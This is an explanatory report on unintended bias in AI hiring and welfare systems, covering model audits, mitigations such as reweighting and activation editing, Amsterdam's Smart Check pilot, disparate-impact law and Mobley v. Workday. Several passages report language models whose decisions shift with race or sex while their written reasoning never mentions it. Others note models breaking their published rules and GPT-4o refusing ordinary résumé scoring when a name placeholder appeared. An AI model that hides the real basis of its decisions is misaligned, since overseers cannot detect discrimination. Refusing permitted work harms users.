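White candidates had the lowest average score whether the job advert used "cultural fit" or inclusive wording. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the "cultural fit" wording as a penalty on non-White candidates because it lowered their scores most, but those scores started higher. An employer who changed to inclusive wording would raise everybody's scores and widen the gap between White candidates and the rest. The models in this study were small, and the prompts stated each candidate's race or sex, so the effects may be weaker in a larger model that sees only a name.

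Names are an imperfect signal of group membership because they can also suggest social class, age or nationality, and a model may not connect every name with the intended group. Hofmann and colleagues found strong prejudice when the signal was dialect, so a model that treats names equally may still treat people unequally. Removing names may not prevent bias either. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés that still contained subtle social and cultural clues, and found that the amount of bias depended on whether the models scored candidates or compared them directly.

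Some of the disagreement may come from whether models reason before they answer. Gao and colleagues switched reasoning off, and Vohra and Ravikiran did the same where they could. When Vohra and Ravikiran switched it on for two models, the advantage for Black applicants in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that reasoning made judgements more consistent across groups in three of five models and less consistent in none, though the task was moral judgement, not hiring.

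In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, asking a model to justify its decision tended to increase bias. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that models whose decisions vary with ethnicity or sex virtually never mention this in their written reasoning, so reading that reasoning is a poor way to detect discrimination.

### Are the systems reliable enough to use?

A hiring system can be unfair to an applicant without favouring any group, because its decisions may be partly random. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, tested two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 572 CVs for 11 jobs. They had each model score the same CVs seven times, then compared each run's top five for each job with the top five by average score. In a typical run, 30 per cent of GPT-6 Luna's shortlist and 18 per cent of GPT-6.1 Sol's differed from the shortlist based on average scores,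 or about one or two places in five.

Adding a candidate's race, sex or origin had no statistically significant effect on either model's scores. But adding these details changed the shortlists about as much as running the model again did, so random variation could have hidden a real bias. Ul Haq and colleagues also tested Jev, a "decision model" that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Its scores barely changed between runs, which made small biases visible. For example, candidates with Black-sounding names scored 0.24 points out of 100 higher than those with White-sounding names, and those with Asian names scored 0.11 lower.

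A model can be consistent without being accurate. Another decision model, Laya, gave identical scores every time but was barely better than guessing at telling suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. The other three models were only moderately better, each ranking a random suitable candidate above a random unsuitable one 63 to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The form of the decision also affects how well a system works. For *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) took suitable résumés for 14 jobs in India and added or removed qualifications to make 210 résumés. They compared six ways of asking four models to judge them. Scores out of 100 reflected changes in qualifications better than yes-or-no decisions did. After the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, one model's average score fell from 72 to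 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the résumé every time.

When the models compared two résumés, all four picked the stronger one much more often if it came second. Two of them picked the weaker résumé more than half the time when the stronger one came first. Vohra and Ravikiran found the opposite, an advantage for the first position, so an employer can't correct for order without testing its own model. The same score also meant different things in different models, since the cutoff that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73.

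Roy and colleagues tested Indian surnames that suggest membership of a disadvantaged caste or tribe. They found no significant effect on average, but some individual differences were very large. One model gave the same surgeon's résumé 30 points under the name Rahul Damor and 70 under Rahul Tiwari. In other cases, the surname from the disadvantaged group scored higher. The researchers picked out these cases afterwards, so the examples show that such differences can happen but not how often.

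### When many employers use similar models

If one employer wrongly rejects you, another may still hire you, but if every employer uses the same system, the same mistake can get you rejected everywhere. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4 million real applications from 2018 to 2022 to 156 employers that all used the vendor pymetrics. The vendor's systems did not use language models, but scored applicants on how they played online games.

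On average, these systems rejected 42 per cent of applications. If every application independently had the same 42 per cent chance of rejection, about one in 6,000 people who applied for ten positions would be rejected for all of them (0.418¹⁰ = 0.00016). In the real data, 4 per cent of people who applied for ten positions were rejected for all of them. Part of the difference may be that some people are less suited to most jobs or apply for more selective ones. Shared software also played a part, because some employers used exactly the same model, so a rejection by one meant a rejection by the others.

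Here too, the average hid larger racial differences in some jobs. Across all positions, the systems recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of White ones, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold American regulators usually use. But in 10.6 per cent of jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and unlikely to be due to chance. About a quarter of Black people's applications went to those jobs.

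Applicants may be turned down everywhere even if firms use different language models, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen independently, about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of that agreement was justified, because all the firms were filling the same job.

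Bone and colleagues found that post-training increases this agreement between models. The share of applicants rejected by at least nine of ten models rose from 5.6 per cent before post-training to 17.3 per cent after. Most of the rise came from models agreeing more about qualifications, which is what employers want. But after post-training, the share was 20.1 per cent for older applicants and 14.5 per cent for younger ones.

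*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) replies that a single shared algorithm need not exclude a group more than many different ones do. Many algorithms are less likely to all be biased against a group than one is, but they can still exclude people in other ways. The age results show how this could happen, since older applicants did worse with most of the ten models even though each came from a different company.

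## What can designers do to prevent it?

Before training, designers can change the data or the target the system learns to predict. They can also change the objective during training, or the cutoffs that turn scores into decisions afterwards. With a language model, they can also change the post-training, the instructions, and the numbers inside the model while it runs. Most of these changes shrink the gap between groups that the designer measures, but that gap can return when the system is used on new cases, and closing it can widen other gaps.

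### Data and target

To reweight the data, a designer makes some past cases count more in training than others:

weight = number of such cases if group made no difference / actual number

In the earlier example, the firm's managers hired 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 30 of 100 from an equally qualified second group, and the model saw only each applicant's district. If group had made no difference, the managers would have hired 40 from each. Each person hired from the first group therefore gets a weight of 40/50 = 0.8, and each person hired from the second gets 40/30 = 1.33. Rejected applicants get weights of 1.2 in the first group and 0.86 in the second. The managers hired 46 people from district 1 and 34 from district 2, but with these weights each district counts as 40 hires out of 100. A model trained with these weights scores applicants from both districts at 0.40.

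That result is fair because the groups were equally qualified. If the managers had good reasons for part of the difference, the weights would remove that part too.

Collecting more cases from a group helps if the group is underrepresented in the data and its records are sound. It does not correct unfair records, which did far more damage than underrepresentation in the 2025 experiments that compared the two.

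Changing what the system is trained to predict can help more, as it did for the American health-care algorithm, but only if the designer has data on a more suitable outcome.

Deleting the protected trait is seldom enough, because other facts can stand in for it. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, argues for keeping the trait during training and leaving it out of the final model. Suppose the firm trains its model on both district and group. District did not influence the managers, so the model starts everyone at 0.3 and adds 0.2 for the first group. The firm then replaces the amount added for group with its average, 0.1, so everyone scores 0.4. When the model was trained without group, it wrongly attributed the difference to district. If district did affect the work, for example through long commutes, the model would keep that effect.

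The law complicates prevention. *Conscientious Classification* (d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta, 2019) distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people worse because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, which means putting a group at a disadvantage through other factors without adequate justification. A model that uses the trait risks disparate treatment, but every remedy the paper surveys requires a record of the trait.

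Žliobaitė's compromise would pass a simple test that d'Alessandro and colleagues describe. An auditor runs representative cases through the model twice, changing only the trait, and averages the differences in outcome. The final model does not use the trait, so the average is zero. Even so, Žliobaitė reports that lawyers want the trait removed altogether.

### Limits during training

After changing the data, a designer still has to check whether the trained model is fair. Thomas and colleagues made the check part of training. They call their method Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user chooses a limit on some harm and the highest risk of breaking that limit that they will accept:

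Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the training data and a is the training procedure, so a(D) is the rule the procedure produces from D. The function g measures harm, and any value above zero breaks the limit. To keep the gap between men's and women's average errors within 0.05, for example, g would be the size of the gap minus 0.05. Delta (δ) is the accepted risk of breaking the limit, so with δ = 0.05 the procedure must have at least a 95 per cent chance of returning a rule that stays within it.

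The procedure can only estimate g from data, so it uses a statistical test to allow for chance. Suppose a candidate rule has a gap of 0.02 on cases held back for the test, with a standard error of 0.01. The true gap probably lies between 0.00 and 0.04, so the rule passes. With a quarter as many cases, the standard error would be 0.02 and the range would be −0.02 to 0.06, so the procedure would have to find another rule or return none.

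A designer could instead subtract a penalty for unfairness from the objective, but would then have to decide how much accuracy to give up for each point of unfairness avoided. The Seldonian method only requires the user to state a limit on unfairness.

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on records of 43,303 students, predicting grades in the first three semesters of university from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods (least squares, a neural network and a random forest) predicted much higher grades for men than they earned and much lower grades for women. Two Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 of each other with about 95 per cent probability. This limit can reduce accuracy, since a rule that has to respect it can't fit the past grades better than the best rule without it.

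In a second test, a simulation of type 1 diabetes, the system chose how much insulin a patient should inject before meals. A standard method often returned treatments that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian method never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the starting treatment with three to six months of data.

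The guarantee covers only the harm the user chose to limit, and only future cases that resemble the data, so a university that changed its entrance exams would lose the guarantee. A limit on the gap between men and women also doesn't protect a smaller group, such as older women, because errors about them may cancel out in the average.

### Different cutoffs for different groups

A designer can also change how a model's scores become decisions without changing the model. Suppose a lender scores 100 applicants from each of two groups by their chance of repaying. A single cutoff of 0.7 approves 80 people in group A and 60 in group B. The lender could approve 70 in each by raising group A's cutoff to 0.8 and lowering group B's to 0.5. If the 10 people who lose loans each have a 0.7 chance of repaying and the 10 who gain them each have a 0.5 chance, the lender can expect two more defaults among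 its 140 loans.

These drawbacks are often small, as the estimates by Dai and colleagues suggest. Separate cutoffs can even improve decisions when a score is wrong for one group. For instance, a lower cutoff for Asian patients would have sent more of the right people for screening, because the diabetes model underestimated their risk.

Setting a different cutoff for each group creates a larger legal problem. The lender would refuse someone in group A with a score of 0.7 and approve someone in group B with a score of 0.5, solely because of their group. This fails the test of running each case twice with only the group changed, and d'Alessandro and colleagues point out that the law forbids any use of many protected traits in credit and employment. The lender also has to know everyone's group and choose what to equalise, since approval rates, error rates and the meaning of a score usually can't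 all be equal across groups.

### Post-training and written principles

Post-training can change how a language model treats a whole group, but the result is hard to control. Post-training may be why many of the newer models that Gao and colleagues audited tended to favour Black applicants and women.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* found a similar bias, in favour of women, in Japan, where women hold only about 11 per cent of management posts. The researchers gave five models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names. On a ten-point scale, women scored 0.16 points higher than men with the same résumé. The models even rated women as a better fit for Japanese workplace culture. The gap was largest for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, while for Llama 3.3 it could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that post-training overcorrected for older bias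 against women, but they can't prove it because the five models differ in too many other ways.

Human ratings are a poor tool against gaps in how a system treats different groups, because a rater usually judges one request at a time. Inviting a particular woman to interview and turning down a particular man can each be a good answer. The bias appears only when somebody compares hundreds or thousands of answers.

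Companies can replace some of the ratings with written principles. In one common version, a model picks which of two answers better fits a rule, such as a preference for the less discriminatory answer, and the company trains the chatbot on those choices. This has the same weakness, since a single "yes" or "no" to an applicant breaks no rule. Models also sometimes break their written rules, as OpenAI's models did in tests of the rules it published.

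### Instructions not to discriminate

A firm that rents a language model can't retrain it, but can instruct it not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of fairness principles. They gave models real résumés from information technology workers and varied the details that indicated race and sex.

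When the request was simple, the instructions kept the racial gap in interview rates below 2 percentage points in four open models. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap in Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All the gaps favoured Black candidates.

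Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Cutting the praise of diversity in Meta's text, a possible explanation for the direction of the gaps, left them about the same size. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the problem here either. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the sign of race or sex changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

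More recent tests also provide little evidence that instructions reduce bias. In the Japanese study, telling the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender lowered the average gap from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that chance could explain. The data are also consistent with a reduction of up to 0.07 points, about two-fifths of the gap, and the researchers tried only one wording. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* tested older models and found that neither a sentence about upholding the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion nor a request for reasons reliably reduced bias. Asking for reasons also made the models between 15 and 40 per cent less likely to hire a candidate at all.

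### Removing the clues

Firms can also remove names before the model sees a résumé. In the Japanese study, software replaced each name with a placeholder, and the advantage for women disappeared. This was bound to happen, because the male and female versions of each résumé differed only in the name. Real résumés often contain other important signs of sex.

GPT-4o refused 42 per cent of the requests that contained the filter's placeholder, apparently because the placeholder set off the model's own safety filter. The other four models still gave different scores to about 17 per cent of the identical pairs, although the researchers had used the setting that should make answers repeatable.

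*Small Changes, Big Impact* tested whether removing names from résumés hides a candidate's ethnicity and sex from AI models. The researchers took 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 versions that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Models scored at least 0.93 out of 1 at identifying ethnicity and at least 0.91 at identifying sex. They tended to favour the versions that suggested Chinese or White men. Languages alone revealed ethnicity, while hobbies and activities revealed sex. A firm could delete these sections too, but would then lose facts that matter for some jobs, such as a translator's languages.

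*Beyond the Name* (2026) points out that this experiment always removed languages last, so it can't show how much the other clues reveal on their own. It also warns that tests of such remedies can mislead. Across 41,717 comparisons with nine models, forcing a choice between two résumés made one group's selection rate look only 39 per cent as high as another's. The format of the question and the position of the résumés caused this gap, so a designer who relied on such a test might reject a remedy that worked.

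### Editing race and sex inside the model

Karvonen and Marks got better results by changing the model's internal numbers. As a language model reads, each of its layers represents each word as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers ran a set of invented decisions through the model, with signs of different races, and averaged the activations for each race. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction, u, with a length of 1. They did the same for sex. Along each direction, they took the midpoint between the two groups, b. For any activation v, the edited version is:

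v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u measures how far v lies along the direction. For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, and race affects only the first, which averages 3 for one group and 1 for the other. Then u is (1, 0) and b is 2. An activation of (2.8, 5) becomes (2, 5). The first number becomes 2 for every candidate, and the second doesn't change. The researchers applied this edit to every word in every layer.

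On the same realistic prompts where the instructions had failed, the edit usually cut the gaps to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college, such as an alumni group at historically Black Howard University or mostly White Georgetown. The directions came from invented decisions that had nothing to do with these colleges, so the edit did more than hide particular names.

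The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points out of 100 for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2, and 1.1 and 3.7 for two sizes of Gemma 3. Setting the race and sex directions to zero instead of the midpoint stopped Gemma 3 from giving valid answers. The edit changed the share of candidates that models accepted in unbiased settings by at most 1.8 points. These results do not show whether the edited models still choose the best candidates. The study covered only Black and White candidates and only men and women. The edit also requires access to the model's weights, which employers who rent GPT or Claude do not have.

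*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) suggests a further limit on what audits can detect. It found an internal direction for expertise that influences hiring decisions. The internal signals that affect hiring differed between groups even where the decisions showed no clear difference, so a model can pass an audit and still represent groups differently. That may be one reason gaps reappear when a prompt changes.

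*LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) used a cruder edit, which adds a direction to the activations, to make a small Gemma 3 model rewrite prejudiced sentences. The researchers sorted the 47 rewrites by type of failure. In 25 cases, the model could not both change the sentence enough and stay faithful to it. In five, some of the prejudice survived. For example, the model turned "Boys are careless" into a claim that people of all genders lack awareness and responsibility, which kept the insult.

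### Amsterdam's welfare check

Amsterdam combined several of these measures in one system and then abandoned it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that might contain errors. Caseworkers normally flag these applications for investigators, who can demand bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted to find more errors with fewer investigations, and expected to save €2.4 million a year.

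Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their total assets and whether they had applied for benefits before. Its designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that lets people see how it reaches a score. The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

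A council of benefit recipients and their advocates objected to the model, and the city dropped age and several other facts about applicants from it in response. But in March 2022 the council called for the project to stop. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

The city decided that a fair model would wrongly flag the same share of applicants in every group. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

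| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three measures, but flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The figures imply that about 47 per cent of the Dutch applications and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch ones in the data were worth investigating. With rates that different, an imperfect model can't be fair by every measure. The rates may be unreliable, because they depend on the judgement of earlier investigators.

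The first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often.

The designers responded by reweighting the data by nationality. Among past cases worth investigating, they gave people with Western nationalities more weight and everyone else less, and they did the reverse among the other cases. Almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants were then wrongly flagged. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did a gap between full-time parents and other people, which the designers had not tried to correct.

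In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. This time, it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than non-Dutch people, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. According to Lighthouse Reports, it also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with errors. The city reports on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and made fewer wrong flags, and describes the bias analysis as inconclusive.

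The data from past investigations did not represent new applicants well. More than half of the past cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. This difference could explain why the model flagged too many applicants, which a higher cutoff could have corrected, but it doesn't explain why the bias reversed.

Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women, which is 22 per cent more. With groups of that size, chance typically moves the difference by about 1.6 percentage points, so a gap of 2.2 points would be weak evidence of a real difference. A larger pilot could have shown more clearly whether the reversal was real, but it would have exposed more people to investigations prompted by a model that might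 be discriminating against them.

Some of the team wanted another year to refine the model. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, who, according to its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch people.

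### Harms that nobody specified

A city spokesperson later said that the bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports obtained results that compared parents with other people, so it could see that the model treated parents worse. A limit on wrong flags for parents would have been no harder to write than the one for nationality, but somebody would have had to think of it. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address harms the user never considered.

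A longer list of groups would help only up to a point. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned that a model fair to migrants overall could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Ten traits with two possible values each make 1,024 combinations, and the pilot had fewer than two applications per combination. Rathenau Instituut's *Non discriminatie bij algoritmes* (2022), a report to the Dutch parliament, concludes that people can detect discrimination by learning systems but can't rule it out completely.

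De Zwart also asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied for it. The fairness tests on Smart Check could not have prompted that question, because they compared only applicants.

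## What must the organisations that use a system do about bias nobody intended?

An organisation can be legally responsible for an unfair system even if nobody meant any harm, because American and European law cover discrimination by effect as well as by intent. Laws that require precautions, such as testing a hiring tool before using it, are newer and weaker, and some of the most important do not apply yet.

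### Is "accident" the right word?

AI safety researchers would class much unintended bias as an accident, because the system caused harm that its designer did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* objects to the term, using cases that seem to fit it well. In one, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 after its software failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber was testing an unfinished system on public roads, so such failures were to be expected. Its managers could review the test drivers' behaviour afterwards but rarely did, and federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

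The paper also objects that the usual definition starts from what the designer wanted, and so assumes that the designer meant well. A company may know that its goal is bad for somebody else and pursue it anyway. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, adds that institutions can cause harm that no change to the model would prevent. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, relying partly on a risk classification system. Many families fell into debt and had to sell their homes. Dobbe blames both illegitimate inputs and a process that took no account of what a wrong accusation does to a family.

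The word "accident" can be defended because it describes intent and leaves responsibility open. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message has had an accident and is still to blame. The 2016 definition that critics quote, from Amodei and colleagues, also includes harm caused by carelessness. The distinction is useful to engineers, who learn from it that there is no malicious line of code to delete.

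The critics have a stronger objection to the word "unexpected", which is also part of that definition. Amazon's team knew by 2015 that its recruiting models favoured men. If the company had gone on to rely on them, it could not usefully have called it an accident when they marked down another woman.

A trained model can also hide deliberate discrimination, which Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst call masking in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016). A prejudiced manager can choose slanted examples or an input that reveals group membership, then blame the result on the model. The firm in the earlier example scored applicants only by district and accepted 80 people from one group and 20 from another. A manager who wanted that result could have chosen district to get it, and the model would be identical to the one a careless manager built. Barocas and Selbst think that discrimination by data mining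 is almost always unintentional, but an outsider often can't tell whether it was intended, which is a practical reason for the law to look at effects.

### How the law treats intent and effect

American employment law has prohibited some unintentional discrimination since 1971, when the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for jobs in all but its lowest-paid department, where it had openly confined Black workers until 1965. Neither requirement had been shown to predict who would do the jobs well, and both excluded far more Black workers than White ones. The Court held that the requirements were illegal whatever the company had intended. Congress wrote this doctrine, known as disparate impact, into the main employment discrimination statute in 1991.

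The University of Miami law review article *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact case. First, the person suing must identify a specific practice that looks neutral but has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The employer can then answer that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The person suing can still win by naming an alternative the employer refused to adopt that would meet its needs without the significant effect.

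The last step matters a great deal for trained models because, as Dai and colleagues showed, designers can often find a fairer model that is almost as accurate. An employer who never looked for such a model may have trouble arguing that it needed the one it used. But the person suing has the harder job, because finding a fairer model usually requires access to the employer's data.

European law on indirect discrimination similarly lets an employer defend a neutral rule by showing that the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

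### The four-fifths rule

American regulators have a rule of thumb for the first step, which they published in guidelines on employee selection in 1978. They divide a group's selection rate by the rate of the group that does best, and treat a result below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of a harmful effect. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a firm, and its system selects 500 of the men and 300 of the women for interview:

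ratio = 30% / 50% = 0.6

That is below 0.8. The firm would have to interview at least 400 of the women to reach the threshold.

The ratio does not reflect the number of applicants. If 20 men and 20 women had applied and the firm had interviewed 10 and 6 of them, the ratio would also be 0.6, but chance could easily produce that difference. With 10,000 applicants of each sex and rates of 50 and 45 per cent, the ratio would be 0.9, well above the threshold, yet the gap would be about seven times its standard error. Under the guidelines, a low ratio based on few people may mean little, and a smaller gap can still count if it is significant both statistically and in practice.

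The test has another weakness when a system selects people for something bad. The Dutch education agency DUO flagged about 28 per cent of students with a non-European background as high-risk, and 18 per cent of other students. If not being flagged counts as being selected, the rates are 72 and 82 per cent and the ratio is 0.88, which passes, even though the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination. Dividing the flag rates instead gives 18/28, or 0.64, which fails. Auditors should report both ratios, because the same figures can produce either result.

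### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It told agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws on that basis. The order argues that the doctrine pushes employers to balance their workforce by race to avoid being sued, and so to treat individuals unequally. The objection has some force, since a firm that sets a different cutoff for each group does treat individuals unequally. But the doctrine doesn't require equal results, because an employer can defend a practice by showing that it is necessary.

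A president can't repeal a statute by order, so workers can still sue. Jerry Maatman, a lawyer who defends employers, pointed out on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that private plaintiffs are still pursuing the legal theory the order told federal agencies to drop. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the employment laws, had already removed its AI guidance from its website in January 2025.

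Private lawsuits are a poor substitute for enforcement by an agency, because a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection. The evidence of disparate impact lies in thousands of decisions that only the employer or its software vendor can see.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important test of these rules for AI is a case against Workday, whose software many employers use to receive and screen job applications. Workday says it processed almost a million applications a day in 2024. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. Mobley alleges applying for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used Workday's screening and being rejected for all of them.

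Workday is not the employer, so the court first had to decide whether discrimination law covered it. As Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, Judge Rita Lin did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not recruit candidates. But Workday could be its customers' agent, since they had plausibly given it the traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and let those about disparate impact go ahead.

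In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 nationwide. Workday then argued that federal age law protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts had taken that view. Lin rejected the argument in March 2026, so the question may well go to a higher court.

Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe the latest major ruling, issued on 22 June 2026, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. An applicant in another state can therefore sue under California law over conduct in California. Lin also held that under California law an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated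 activities, rejecting Workday's argument that its liability should depend on its customers' liability.

Lin also let one plaintiff, who according to HR Dive has asthma and has survived cancer, continue with a claim based on stand-ins for disability. The complaint alleges that hiring tools can screen people out for signs of illness, such as medical leave or patterns that fit treatment and recovery. Lin dismissed a new claim of discrimination against an Asian American applicant, but only because the plaintiffs had not asked for permission to add it.

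These rulings don't decide whether Workday's tools discriminate, because at this stage a judge asks only whether the allegations would be unlawful if true. Workday calls the claims false. It told The Spokesman-Review, for *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, that its tools do not make hiring decisions, that customers keep full control, and that the tools look only at qualifications and not at protected traits. Ignoring protected traits is a weak defence against disparate impact, because other facts can reveal them. The argument about customer control is stronger, but how strong depends on how often recruiters overrule the software.

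In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a much larger class of applicants (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). They say that Workday applied the same screening logic across its customers, so a court can decide for all the applicants at once whether that logic has a disparate impact. This would be harder to show if customers configured the tools very differently.

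### Testing on the organisation's own cases

An employer that buys a tool usually gets the vendor's test results, but these can be misleading because a model may perform differently on another organisation's cases. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used commercial model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital system. Its developer had reported that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it at least 76 per cent of the time. In Michigan the figure was 63 per cent. The model raised an alert for 18 per cent of hospital stays but still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

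Averages over many customers can hide unfairness as well as inaccuracy. In the hiring data that Bommasani and colleagues examined, the vendor's systems passed the four-fifths rule for Black applicants overall but failed it in about a tenth of jobs. An employer offering one of those jobs could have found this out only by checking the systems' results for its own applicants.

A small employer may have too few applicants for the check to be informative. With 200 applicants from each group and selection rates near 50 per cent, the standard error of the gap is 5 percentage points, so the test can reliably detect only gaps of about 14 points or more. Rates of 50 and 39 per cent fail the four-fifths rule, but the test would often miss that 11-point gap. About 400 applicants from each group would lower the smallest reliably detectable gap to 10 points. Paired audits need no real applicants, but their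 results depend heavily on how the auditor words the question.

### Monitoring after launch

Amsterdam's welfare model shows why one test before launch isn't enough, because its bias reversed when the city tried it on new applications. The city noticed because it ran a pilot and counted the results, which DUO did not do.

Monitoring also has to be somebody's job, as it evidently wasn't among Uber's managers. Even then, it can miss a model's wrongful rejection of a group, because an employer learns how the people it hired turned out but not how the people it rejected would have done. The remedy is to interview some people about whom the model is uncertain. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman tested this in a simulation using a large American firm's recruiting records. An ordinary model improved on the recruiters' choices but selected far fewer Black and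 Hispanic applicants. A model that gave extra credit to kinds of applicants it had seen less often also improved on the recruiters' choices, and it selected a more diverse group. Because the simulation used past records, the firm's real results might have differed.

Dobbe points out that monitoring only the model can't catch the feedback loops of crime prediction, because those loops depend on where police make arrests. An organisation also has to monitor what its staff do with the predictions.

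### Human review

The most popular safeguard is to have a person approve each decision, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job with simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, people followed them in up to 90 per cent of cases. Doctors likewise did little to correct the racial gap in the American health-care algorithm's scores.

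Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate, and their decisions narrowed the racial gap that the score alone would have produced. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) examined four years of these decisions. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated was 9 per cent, and would have been 20 per cent had the county followed the score alone. The workers said that they looked at the whole case and allowed for things the score left out. The smaller gap doesn't prove that they made better decisions about each child, but they clearly did more than approve the score.

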